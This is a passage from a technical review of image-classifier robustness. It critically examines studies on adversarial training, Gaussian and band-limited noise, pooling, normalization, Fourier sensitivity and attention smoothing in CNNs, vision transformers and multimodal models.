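Compared with normal training, adversarial training lowered ConvNeXt-B's score on ImageNet-C by 14 points and Swin-B's by 6, while raising both networks' scores on Stylized-ImageNet. But the plain ViT-B improved slightly even on ImageNet-C. Liu and colleagues suppose that adversarial images act as extra augmentation for an architecture with so few built-in assumptions about images.

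ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L have remained reference points. The leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Reznik and colleagues consulted its ImageNet ranking at 4/255 in February 2025, when the top 24 included both networks, their Base versions, and three other entries built on one or the other. They then used the two networks, along with ResNet-101 and ViT-B, in an experiment with human observers, which a later section describes. They also confirmed the figures of 60.1% and 62.3% on the same 1,000 images.

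### Adversarial training of transformers in 2026

For years, researchers adversarially trained transformers with methods developed on convolutional networks, but recent work has tried to adapt the training to transformers. *S2O* (2026) adds a term based on the statistics of the weights to ordinary adversarial training. This raised robust accuracy on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, by 2.2 points for ViT-B and 3.4 for DeiT-S. Both networks trained with SGD and only light augmentation, a combination that had worked badly for DeiT-S in 2021, but they started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet and trained for just 40 epochs.

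*Towards Robust Vision Transformers* (CVPR 2026) reports that adversarially trained transformers rely more, in their early layers, on relations between distant patches than between neighbouring ones. The paper infers that this may conflict with hybrid designs that add the local assumptions of convolutional networks, and proposes a two-stage training scheme to reduce the conflict. The results of Liu and colleagues are some evidence against a strong form of this idea, because Swin, which confines attention to local windows, was clearly more robust than the plain ViT.

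A theoretical result from the same year raises the possibility that adversarial training can switch attention off. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, study a simplified transformer with two classes. Each input has M patches. One carries the signal, a fixed vector μ that depends on the class, and the rest are Gaussian noise. The attacker may move every patch by a distance of at most τ. The outcome depends on τ:

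1. If τ is below roughly ‖μ‖ / log d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, training proceeds much as it would without an attacker, and attention learns to favour the signal patch.
2. If τ is larger than that but still below the order of ‖μ‖, the perturbations cancel the updates that would separate signal from noise. The attention weights stay close to their starting value of 1/M for every patch.
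3. If τ is larger still, the network no longer generalizes well.

In the second case the output reduces to

f(x₁, …, x_M) ≈ (1/M) · (v·x₁ + v·x₂ + … + v·x_M),

where v is a single learned vector. This is a linear classifier applied to the average patch. It can still be robust: given enough training examples and a strong enough signal, Zhang and colleagues prove that its error under attack is at most exp(−K(1 − τ/‖μ‖)²), where K grows with the strength of the signal relative to the noise. In this model, then, a transformer can withstand moderate attacks without making any use of attention.

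Attention weights in real networks probably do not become completely uniform. The model has no nonlinear layers apart from attention, its output layer is fixed, and all the useful information is in one patch. In the full-sized transformers of *Towards Robust Vision Transformers*, the attention maps after adversarial training still highlight meaningful parts of objects, which uniform weights could not do.

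## Gaussian noise on 1,174 pretrained models

ResNet-50 and DeiT-S differ in many parts, even when they are trained the same way. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tried to measure the effect of each part separately, using Gaussian noise. They compared accuracy on ImageNet with and without noise for all 1,174 pretrained models in timm, a public library of image networks. The noise was strong, with a standard deviation between 20% and 44% of the full brightness range.

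The library contains many near-twins, such as two ViT-B networks with the same training recipe but patches of 16 and 32 pixels. Comparing these pairs, and ResNets that they trained themselves, Kim and colleagues found four patterns. These features went with better resistance to noise:

- larger filters in the first layer or, in a transformer, larger patches;
- a lower input resolution, such as 224 rather than 384 pixels a side;
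- average pooling rather than max pooling;
- ordinary supervised pretraining of a transformer rather than CLIP's pretraining on captions.

### Ranks and accuracies

Kim and colleagues measured the robustness of the pretrained models by rank. They ordered all 1,174 by clean accuracy and again by accuracy under noise, then counted how many places each model moved. The largest rise they highlight is 506 places, by a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches trained on ImageNet alone. The version with 16-pixel patches rose only 375 places, but it was still more accurate under noise (62.2% against 58.4%). Noise reduced the two models' accuracy by almost the same amount, 16.9 and 16.5 points.

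The network with 32-pixel patches started in 1,075th place, so it had over a thousand models to overtake. A model that starts 49th can rise 48 places at most. The ViT-B series pretrained on ImageNet-21k, at 224 pixels, shows how misleading this can be:

| Patch size | Clean | With noise | Points lost | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.8% | 73.5% | 12.3 | 145 → 118 |
| 16 | 84.5% | 71.2% | 13.3 | 257 → 192 |
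| 32 | 80.7% | 65.3% | 15.4 | 719 → 392 |

Models with the largest patches lose the most accuracy under noise but rise the most in rank. Noise widens the accuracy gap between models with patch sizes 16 and 32 from 3.8 to 5.9 points but narrows their rank gap from 462 places to 200, because the accuracies of all the models are much closer together without noise than with it.

The main results of Kim and colleagues allow nine comparisons between neighbouring patch sizes. The larger patch loses fewer accuracy points in four and more in five, and the smaller patch is more accurate under noise in all nine. Weaker models have less accuracy to lose, so this measure should favour the larger patches, but the larger patches still show no consistent advantage.

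*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) offers a better measure, called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on standard images, acc₂ is its accuracy on altered ones, and β gives the expected accuracy on altered images for an ordinary model with the same acc₁. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second model's one-point lead on altered images may only reflect its higher accuracy on standard ones.

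Kim and colleagues defend their use of ranks in an appendix. If accuracy falls linearly as noise grows, a model whose accuracy falls more slowly eventually passes one that started ahead, and the change in rank counts how many models it passes. That is true, but the number of models ahead of it still depends on its starting accuracy.

The evidence for the resolution pattern is much stronger. In all twelve pairs that differ only in resolution, the higher-resolution network loses more accuracy, by 0.2 to 12.8 points. In nine of them it is less accurate under noise, although it is always more accurate on clean images.

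Comparing ranks also obscures the clearest trend in these data, which is that larger ViTs lose fewer points. The tiny, small, base and large ViTs lose 35.1, 19.0, 13.3 and 9.2 points respectively when all use 16-pixel patches, a resolution of 224 and the same pretraining. Their changes in rank show no trend, and Kim and colleagues concluded that model size matters much less than patch size and resolution. The training recipe also matters a great deal. Five versions of ViT-B with the same patch size and resolution lose between 10.6 and 23.1 points.

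### How a wide filter averages out noise

Kim and colleagues also offer a theory of why the first layer should matter. A filter with weights wᵢ sees pixel values xᵢ plus noise ηᵢ, so its output is

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢηᵢ.

If the noise values are independent with variance σ², the second sum has variance σ² Σ wᵢ². The filter therefore multiplies the noise energy by Σ wᵢ², which is called the noise gain. A filter that averages k × k pixels has k² weights of 1/k² each, so its gain is k² · (1/k²)² = 1/k². The gain is 1/256 for k = 16 and 1/1,024 for k = 32, so doubling the width quarters the noise energy.

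The theorem extends this to any filter whose response fades quickly enough at high image frequencies. It assumes that at distance r from zero frequency the response is at most (1 + βkr)^(−1−δ), for some positive constants β and δ. Because Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, the gain is the average squared response. The number of frequencies at distance r grows in proportion to r, which gives, with a constant A,

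γ(k) ≤ A ∫ r (1 + βkr)^(−2−2δ) dr.

Substituting u = 1 + βkr takes a factor of 1/(β²k²) out of the integral and leaves ∫ (u − 1) u^(−2−2δ) du, which stays finite however large k is, so γ(k) ≤ C/k². Geometrically, doubling the filter's width halves the radius of the disc of frequencies it lets through, which reduces the disc's area to a quarter.

Lowering an image's resolution has a similar effect. Shrinking the image by a factor s, with proper averaging beforehand, leaves at most C′/s² of the noise energy in each remaining pixel. Going from 384 to 224 pixels gives s ≈ 1.71 and leaves roughly 34%. This applies to noise present before the image is shrunk, such as camera sensor noise.

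*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, still describes this theory in its abstract as "converting observed correlations into causal mechanisms". That claim is too strong for patch size. The theorem covers only the noise, but a wide average also removes detail that the network may need. A trained filter also doesn't have to average, and Kim and colleagues checked their assumption only on two textbook blurring filters, not on filters from trained networks. The first layer of a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches turns the 768 values of each patch into 768 new numbers, so it can pass on everything in the patch, including the noise. This may be why larger patches don't give the predicted advantage.

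The controlled runs fit the theory better. Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five small datasets (pets, Caltech-101's everyday objects, aircraft, birds and cars, with 7,000 to 16,000 images each). They changed the width of the first filters or the resolution, repeated every run five times, and added noise only at test time, at half the strength used on ImageNet. Wider filters and lower resolutions both raised accuracy on noisy images, and the errors fell roughly quadratically, in line with the theorem. These runs compare accuracies directly, which avoids the problem with ranks. They are evidence that filter width and resolution affect noise sensitivity in a convolutional network trained on little data.

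Averaging might also explain part of the benefit Wang and colleagues got from putting 16-pixel patches into a ResNet, though only three of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are types of noise.

### Average and max pooling

Suppose all nine values in one of ResNet's 3 × 3 max-pooling windows are equal and each receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Their average is unbiased, and its error has variance σ²/9. Their maximum is the value the noise raised most, so it overshoots by about 1.49σ on average. Its mean squared error is 2.56σ², or 23 times that of the average.

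The bias is never negative, because the maximum is at least as large as the noisy value at the position that was largest without noise, and that value is correct on average. If one position exceeds the others by much more than the noise, it nearly always remains the largest and the bias disappears. The maximum is then a single noisy value with mean squared error σ², which is still nine times that of the average.

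This does not show which kind of pooling is better for a network. If a window contains a single peak of height h, much larger than σ, and zeros elsewhere, averaging shrinks the peak to h/9 but the noise only to σ/3, so the peak stands out three times less clearly than it does after max pooling. Neighbouring filters also cover overlapping pixels, so their noise is not independent and averaging removes less of it.

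The experiments favour averaging anyway. Kim and colleagues replaced the max pooling after the first filters of ResNet-50-D, a variant with three small filters in place of the 7 × 7 one, and measured test accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Clean, max | Clean, average | Noisy, max | Noisy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 85.3 | 84.8 | 47.8 | 53.6 |
| Caltech-101 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 59.8 | 61.6 |
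| Aircraft | 68.8 | 69.6 | 31.5 | 44.8 |
| Birds | 67.3 | 65.9 | 26.0 | 31.1 |
| Cars | 84.8 | 83.2 | 54.8 | 55.3 |

Clean accuracy changes by at most 1.6 points, so differences in clean accuracy cannot explain the gains. Average pooling also did better on all five datasets in the plain ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101-D, although some of these gains are smaller than the spread between repeated runs. These results are the study's best evidence that a single part of the architecture affects noise sensitivity.

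Kim and colleagues also compared four ResNet variants and attributed their ranking mainly to how the later layers shrink the feature maps. Variant D differs from C only in using average pooling where C skips positions, and it scores 1.3 to 12.7 points higher under noise. But variant S, which shrinks its maps the same way as C and has twice as many filters in its first layers, scores 8 to 21 points lower than C. The number of first-layer filters therefore made more difference than pooling on four of the five datasets, and none of the theorems covers its effect.

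### CLIP's input normalization

Before an image enters a network, software subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides by another. The supervised ViTs in the study divide by 0.5, while CLIP divides red, green and blue by about 0.269, 0.261 and 0.276. Dividing by a smaller number makes any perturbation larger. If the network can amplify a change in its normalized input by at most a factor L (its Lipschitz constant), and s is the smallest divisor, then a perturbation η moves the output by at most

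(L/s) · ‖η‖.

With the same L, CLIP's bound is 0.5/0.261 ≈ 1.91 times as high.

A network with a higher bound is not necessarily more sensitive. The first layer of a ViT is linear, so a network with CLIP's constants could have first-layer weights 1.91 times smaller and compute the same function. The constants can affect sensitivity only through training, for example if the initial weights and learning rate suit one input scale better than another.

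The comparison between CLIP and supervised models is also mixed. Four CLIP versions of ViT-B, fine-tuned on ImageNet, lost 14.9 to 18.2 points under noise. Of four supervised versions, two lost less (10.6 and 13.3), one fell within that range (16.9), and one lost more (20.9).

Kim and colleagues therefore changed the constants directly. They fine-tuned six sets of CLIP weights on the pet photographs, once with CLIP's constants and once with 0.5. Using 0.5 raised test accuracy under noise for all six, by 6.5 to 21.6 points, so the constants clearly matter for these networks. However, the same change raised the accuracy of two supervised ViTs by only 1.0 and 0.7 points. When all the networks used 0.5, the CLIP networks scored between 75.6% and 87.2%, and the supervised ones scored 89.2% and 92.6%. Kim and colleagues call normalization the core factor, but much of the gap remains when the constants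 are the same, and pretraining seems the most likely cause.

They did test pretraining by replacing single blocks of a CLIP network with blocks from a supervised one, and found smaller gains. This is weak evidence, because blocks from two separately trained networks don't work well together. Several swaps also greatly reduced accuracy on clean images.

### Noise during training

Kim and colleagues added noise only at test time. Networks can also train on noisy images, and the best kind of noise might depend on the architecture. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, compared Gaussian noise with impulse noise, which replaces randomly chosen pixel values with black or white. They added noise only in some epochs, which affects clean accuracy a lot. On CIFAR-100, a small-image dataset with 100 classes, a convolutional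 WideResNet had a clean error of 25.7% without noise, 43.4% with Gaussian noise in every epoch, and about 25% with noise in occasional epochs.

They then fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 and a ViT-B on ImageNet. The figures are average error rates on ImageNet-C:

| Network | No noise | Gaussian | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.1% | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| ViT-B | 69.5% | 66.1% | 67.7% |

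Impulse noise worked better for ResNet-50, and Gaussian noise worked better for the ViT. This pattern held when Wiemann and colleagues combined the noise with four other training methods, so it's probably not due to chance.

But the difference may not be due to convolution and attention. The WideResNet is convolutional too, and its error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images was lower with Gaussian noise for all five training methods. When the noise corruptions were left out of the test set, neither kind was consistently better. The ImageNet networks also differed in optimizer, pretraining and length of fine-tuning, and their error rates are strangely high. The ResNet-50 of Hendrycks and Dietterich scored 76.7 relative to AlexNet, so its plain error rate was below 76.7%, while the ResNet-50 here had an error rate of 89.1% without noise training. Differences of one point between networks this weak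 may not carry over to better ones.

Wiemann and colleagues explain the pattern by each architecture's inductive bias. Convolutional networks rely too much on local detail, which impulse noise destroys, while transformers rely too much on large-scale features, which Gaussian noise blurs. They back this with an approximation of the loss L for a small perturbation δ:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇L + ½ δᵀHδ,

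where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the image and H, the Hessian, describes the curvature. Gaussian noise averages to zero, so the middle term vanishes and only a penalty on curvature remains. Impulse noise with probability p moves each value, on average, by p(½ − x), so the middle term stays. They interpret it as a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input.

This explanation has several problems. The average shift p(½ − x) moves every value towards mid-grey, so the middle term describes training on images with lower contrast. That term can be positive or negative, and it can be small even when the gradient is large. The approximation also assumes small changes, but impulse noise turns up to 65% of pixels fully black or white in these experiments. Above all, nothing in the formula depends on the architecture, so it can't explain why the best noise differs between two architectures.

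The claim about local and large-scale features isn't convincing either. Impulse noise hits each pixel value independently, so its random part spreads evenly over image frequencies, as Gaussian noise does. Photographs have far less energy in fine detail than in broad shapes, so either noise should obscure the detail first. Maps of what the networks responded to changed in the expected directions after training, but Wiemann and colleagues show only three images per network, each with the noise that suited it.

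Curvature probably doesn't reliably predict noise robustness in general. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) shows that Gaussian noise added throughout a network penalizes high-frequency components of the function the network learns. This penalty plausibly explains why noise training helps, but it doesn't favour large image features over small ones. In *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026), a training method called RSC made convolutional networks more accurate under noise on CIFAR-100, even though the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a common measure of curvature, rose from 12.4 to 23.6.

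A fair test of noise types would also match their energy. *Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise* (2026) does this when comparing its spatially structured noise with Gaussian noise inside a ResNet-50, to separate the effects of structure and strength. Wiemann and colleagues describe no such control, so an architecture that seems to perform better with one type of noise might just perform better with stronger noise. At a probability of 65%, impulse noise has the same energy as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.40 to 0.57 of the brightness range, depending on the image.

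Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, did match the strength. They froze the early layers of a small convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing, added noise to the output of its second layer, and retrained the remaining layers. Some of the noise was independent for each neuron, and the rest followed the pattern of changes that a particular perturbation causes in that layer. Under strong motion blur, accuracy was 30% without noise, 29% with independent noise and 64% with noise patterned on motion blur. Noise patterned on one natural perturbation rarely helped against a different one, except between closely related kinds such as Gaussian and impulse noise. The best noise for this network depended mostly on which perturbation the network had to withstand.

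## Adding one frequency of noise at a time

Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all image frequencies, so when accuracy drops, we can't tell which frequencies caused it. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested each frequency separately by adding a single wave of fixed size to every test image and recording the error rate. They plotted the results as a Fourier heat map, a square in which each point stands for one wave and its colour shows the error rate, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

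### Fourier heat maps

For each frequency, let U be a wave scaled to an l2 norm of 1. The altered image is

X + r · v · U,

where v sets the size of the wave and r is +1 or −1 at random. Flipping the sign puts crests where the troughs were. Each colour channel gets its own wave.

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used v = 4. Over 32 × 32 pixels, such a wave raises and lowers the brightness by up to 0.18 of the full range, or 45 steps out of 255, so it is easy to see. On ImageNet they used v = 15.7, which changes the brightness by up to about 25 steps over 224 × 224 pixels. The ImageNet maps cover frequencies only up to 31 cycles per image in each direction, out of a possible 112.

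Yin and colleagues tested three WideResNets on CIFAR-10. The one with standard training made many errors when noise was added at any frequency except the lowest ones. The other two, one trained on images with Gaussian noise and one trained adversarially, did far better at high frequencies and somewhat worse at the very lowest. On ImageNet, noise training changed a ResNet-50's pattern of errors in the same way.

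They checked this with random noise confined to a band of frequencies and scaled to a fixed norm. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of the other two networks. With high-frequency noise, the other two did much better than the standard network.

The standard network's robustness to noise at the lowest frequencies is not very surprising. Photographs have most of their energy at those frequencies, so adding a wave of fixed size there changes them relatively little.

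Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, proposed a way to measure sensitivity to each frequency without adding waves. A very small wave changes the loss by roughly r · v times the inner product of U and the loss gradient. The Fourier transform of the gradient contains these products for all frequencies, so one gradient per image is enough. They found that networks are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. The waves used for a heat map are too large for this linear approximation to be reliable, so the heat map and the gradient measure may disagree.

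### Why noise training hurts in fog

Yin and colleagues also tested the networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five levels of corruption severity. They had removed the brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations. The last network in the table had a low-pass filter in front of it.

| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Contrast |
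|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 90.0 | 82.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7 | 92.3 | 79.1 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9 | 78.3 | 88.4 | 94.6 | 95.3 |
| Low-pass filter | 92.4 | 74.5 | 89.3 | 81.9 | 69.2 |

Noise training raised accuracy under shot noise by 25 points and lowered it under reduced contrast by the same amount. To explain this, Yin and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the difference between each corrupted image and the original. Noise and many kinds of blur change the high frequencies a lot relative to what photographs contain there, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change the low ones. Lowering the contrast replaces each pixel value x with x̄ + c(x − x̄), where x̄ is the image's average and c is less than 1. The change is −(1 − c)(x − x̄), a faint negative of the photograph, so it is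 concentrated at low frequencies, as the photograph is.

They hypothesize that noise training and adversarial training teach a network to ignore high frequencies and depend on low ones, which fog and reduced contrast disturb. The low-pass filter result supports this, because the filter forces the same dependence and produces a similar pattern of gains and losses. A mild high-pass filter in front of a ResNet-50 had the opposite effect on ImageNet, raising accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% in fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% at reduced contrast, but lowering it from 44.9% to 39.8% under Gaussian noise.

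Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, changed the dependence on frequency more directly by adding a term to the training loss that shifts the Fourier transform of the network's gradient towards low or high frequencies. They used a ResNet-18 throughout. With one-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on foggy images was 63.0%. Shifting the gradient towards low frequencies lowered this to 56.6%, and shifting it towards high frequencies raised it to 67.2%.

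Both effects are in the expected direction, but the push towards low frequencies also lowered clean accuracy by 4.9 points, which may account for most of the 6.4 points lost in fog. The gain from the opposite push is only about as large as the spread between repeated runs. With standard training, the push towards low frequencies barely changed accuracy in fog (86.2% compared with 86.6%).

Another experiment by Yin and colleagues is evidence against explaining robustness by frequency alone. They trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The noise and fog differ in phase, so they look different. Unlike the noise, fog is a smooth haze that also washes out the image beneath it.

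This suggests another possible cause of the losses, which neither study tested. A network trained on noisy images has learned to ignore faint variations in brightness, because they are usually noise. Fog and reduced contrast make the real content of the image faint, so the network may ignore that too.

The trade-off is also avoidable. AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption in the table, and in the full set it reduced accuracy only on pixelation.

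The effect also occurs in transformers. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) compared networks trained with and without adversarial perturbations of 4/255. On low-contrast images from 16 broad classes, adversarial training reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 83.6% to 29.3% and that of XCiT-S12, a transformer of similar size, from 98.9% to 47.6%. It also reduced their accuracy under uniform noise by 12 and 15 points, whereas the low-frequency hypothesis would predict a gain like the one on CIFAR-10.

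### Band noise on ResNet and ViT

Yin and colleagues used one architecture per dataset, so the differences between their heat maps come from training. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, varied the architecture instead. They trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-Ti, the smallest common vision transformer, with the same optimizer, schedule and strong augmentation. Their altered image is

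x + F⁻¹(F(δ) ⊙ M),

where δ is random noise, F is the Fourier transform, and M is a mask that keeps one band of frequencies and sets the rest to zero. Each band covers a tenth of the range from zero to the highest frequency.

High-frequency noise reduced the ResNet's accuracy much more than the ViT's. Park and Kim describe the ViT as vulnerable to low-frequency noise instead. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) similarly reports that low-pass filtering ImageNet photographs lowers the accuracy of convolutional networks more than that of ViTs.

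The shared training recipe makes this comparison fairer than most, but it was designed for transformers, and parts of it had harmed ResNet-50 in earlier experiments. Park and Kim also roughly matched the networks by training speed rather than accuracy, and measured how far accuracy fell, which favours networks that start with lower accuracy. On CIFAR-100, even their larger ViT-S had an error rate of 30.4%, against 22.0% for a ResNet-18.

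The noise may also be stronger in high-frequency bands, because the formula does not rescale it after masking and a high-frequency band contains more waves than a low-frequency one of the same width. If the bands are rings around zero frequency, the outermost has about 19 times the energy of the innermost. This would make high-frequency noise look more harmful to any single network than it would at equal strength, but it would not affect a comparison of two networks within one band.

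A convolutional network's weakness at high frequencies also depends on its training. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 partly to reproduce the outputs of another ResNet-34 that had learned from an event camera. Such a camera records only changes in brightness, so it mostly picks up edges. The student network withstood band noise better than an ordinary ResNet-34, especially at high frequencies, but its clean accuracy was lower (69.7% versus 73.9%), and it became more vulnerable to noise in the bands it now relied on.

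### Attention as a low-pass filter

Park and Kim explain the transformer's resistance to high-frequency noise by attention, which they regard as a kind of smoothing. For one feature, attention replaces each patch's value zᵢ by a weighted average over all patches,

zⱼ′ = Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ zᵢ,

where the weights Aⱼᵢ come from a softmax function, so they are positive and sum to one for each j. No output can lie outside the range of the inputs. If every weight is at least a, the largest output is at most (1 − a) · max + a · min, and the smallest is at least (1 − a) · min + a · max. The distance between them therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2a or more.

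Suppose two patches have the values 0 and 10, and each gives weight 0.9 to itself and 0.1 to the other. One step turns them into 1 and 9, and the next into 1.8 and 8.2. After 12 steps the difference has fallen from 10 to 0.7, while the average is still 5.

*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2022) proved that repeatedly multiplying by any softmax attention matrix has this effect, whatever the queries and keys, and that only the average remains in the limit. The paper used this result to explain that very deep ViTs perform poorly because their patches become too similar.

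The theorem defines a low-pass filter by this limit, and it counts everything except the average over all patches as "high frequency". It does not imply that a single attention layer removes fine patterns before coarse ones. For example, eight patches in a row might have the values 1 to 8. If the odd-numbered patches attend almost only to each other, and about equally, and the even-numbered patches do the same, the outputs are close to 4, 5, 4, 5 and so on. The layer has then turned a smooth gradient into the fastest alternation possible across eight patches.

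The theorem also covers only the attention matrix, and a transformer block contains several other operations:

- **Value projection.** Before averaging, the network multiplies each patch's vector by a matrix W, which can enlarge the differences between patches. Wang and colleagues bound the growth of these differences by ‖W‖ · √(n e²ᵅ / (e²ᵅ + n − 1)), where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector, n is the number of patches, and α is the largest attention score in absolute value. With 196 patches and α = 1, the square root is about 2.7, so the bound guarantees shrinkage only if ‖W‖ is below 0.37.
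- **Skip connection.** The block adds its input to the output of attention, so the original differences have a way past the averaging. This adds 1 to the bound, which then always exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees any shrinkage.
- **Layers between attention blocks.** These process each patch separately and are nonlinear, so they can create new high frequencies. Squaring a wave, for example, gives a constant plus a wave of twice the frequency, because cos²θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ.

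Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these parts preserve variation between patches, but argue that they amplify the average and the differences by the same factor, and so only delay the smoothing. However, the two factors can differ. If the value and output projections together multiply by −1, attention plus the skip connection computes z − Az. In the two-patch example this gives −1 and 1, which removes the average but leaves a difference, so the block is a high-pass filter.

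Measurements mostly suggest that trained transformers do smooth their inputs. Park and Kim compared the amplitudes of the highest and lowest frequencies in a ViT's feature maps after each layer. Attention nearly always lowered the relative amplitude of the highest frequency, though it raised it in the early layers. The layers between attention blocks also raised it. Park and Kim also note that the softmax proof does not guarantee low-pass behaviour for whole blocks.

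Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by letting the network learn to strengthen the part of each attention matrix that is not a plain average. This and a related change raised the clean accuracy of several transformers by at most 1.1 points. Excessive smoothing therefore seems to be a modest problem in ordinary ViTs. A band-noise test with and without the change would show more directly whether smoothing protects against high-frequency noise.

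Even reliable smoothing might not explain that protection, because attention averages over patches, not pixels. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image becomes a 14 × 14 grid, which can hold at most 7 cycles in each direction, while the noise in these tests goes up to 112 cycles. A wave that alternates from one pixel to the next looks the same in every patch, so it adds the same vector to each, and averaging leaves it intact. Random noise from a high-frequency band differs between patches, but it produces both low- and high-frequency patterns on the patch grid.

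The amount of this noise that enters the network depends first on the layer that turns each patch's pixels into a vector. Patches are therefore at least as plausible an explanation as attention. Using 16-pixel patches also closed most of the gap between a ResNet and DeiT-S on ImageNet-C. The patch explanation is less plausible for Park and Kim's CIFAR transformers, which used patches of only 2 × 2 pixels.

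### Multimodal language models

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied band noise to language models that accept images. They first measured how well each model detects different frequencies. They showed it images of pure band noise at 160 levels of contrast and asked, in 25 different wordings, whether there was a pattern. To the share of "yes" answers at contrast c they fitted the curve

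P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β),

with α and β chosen separately for each frequency and wording. The contrast at which P reaches 50% is the detection threshold, and the model's sensitivity is one divided by this threshold.

They then added band noise of equal variance to photographs from Imagenette and measured how accurately the models classified them. Accuracy fell most when the noise was at the frequencies the models detected best. Removing a band of frequencies from the photographs had a similar but weaker effect. A model that responds strongly to a frequency can use information at that frequency, and noise there also reaches its later layers at full strength.

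The added noise is random, although Hernández-Cámara and colleagues call it adversarial. They measured sensitivity for eight models but report this link for only two, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, both from the same family. The sensitivity curves varied widely between models, and some models' answers changed with the wording of the question. It is too early to say that the link holds for multimodal models in general.

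### Frequency masking during adaptation

A striking difference between architectures appears in a study of test-time adaptation, in which a network keeps adjusting its weights to unlabelled images while in use. Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Family Matters*, fed networks a stream of ImageNet-C images at the highest severity. For each batch they made two extra copies of every image, with 10% and 20% of the frequencies removed at random from a chosen band. They then took one training step that rewarded the network for confident predictions that agreed across the copies. These are the error rates when the removed frequencies came from the lower half of the range:

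| Network | No adaptation | Low-frequency masking |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.9% | 62.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.8% | 44.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 44.6% | 35.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3% | 87.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 43.8% | 85.3% |

The ConvNeXts collapsed during adaptation, while the other networks improved. This does not show that a ConvNeXt with fixed weights fails when an image lacks low frequencies. The weights changed after every batch, and the training step rewarded confidence and agreement even when the predictions were wrong, so early mistakes could reinforce themselves.

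ConvNeXt may simply be harder to adapt. CoTTA, an adaptation method that does not mask frequencies, also raised the errors of both ConvNeXts, to 53.7% and 62.5%. Masking square patches of the image instead lowered the errors to 34.2% and 30.1%, so the choice of mask also matters. Doloriel and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt's patch layer amplifies the distortion from missing frequencies, but ViTs, which also begin with a patch layer, improved.

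The ViT's advantage did not last either. When Doloriel and colleagues ran ViT-B/16 through the whole stream ten times without resetting its weights, its average error under low-frequency masking rose from 43.6% on the first pass to 91.7% on the last.

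## Human and network frequency bands compared

Researchers can run the same kind of band-noise test on people. The method, called critical-band masking, comes from Harvey Fletcher's hearing research around 1940. It relies on the idea that noise interferes with recognition only at frequencies the observer uses. Vision researchers had already used it to show that people recognize letters through a band of image frequencies about 1.6 octaves wide. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used it with photographs to test 14 people and 76 networks on the same task.

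### Measuring the band

The researchers converted ImageNet photographs to grey and cut their contrast to 20%, which leaves room for strong noise before pixels reach black or white. They then added Gaussian noise in one of seven octave-wide bands, centred at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. The noise had a standard deviation of 2%, 4%, 8% or 16% of the brightness range, the same in every band. People had unlimited time to choose among 16 broad classes, such as bear, bottle and truck.

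For each band, Subramanian and colleagues looked for the weakest noise that cut accuracy to 50%. A band scored 4 if the 2% noise was enough, 3 for 4%, 2 for 8%, 1 for 16%, and 0 if even the strongest noise was not enough. To the seven scores they fitted a Gaussian curve,

f(x) = A · exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²)),

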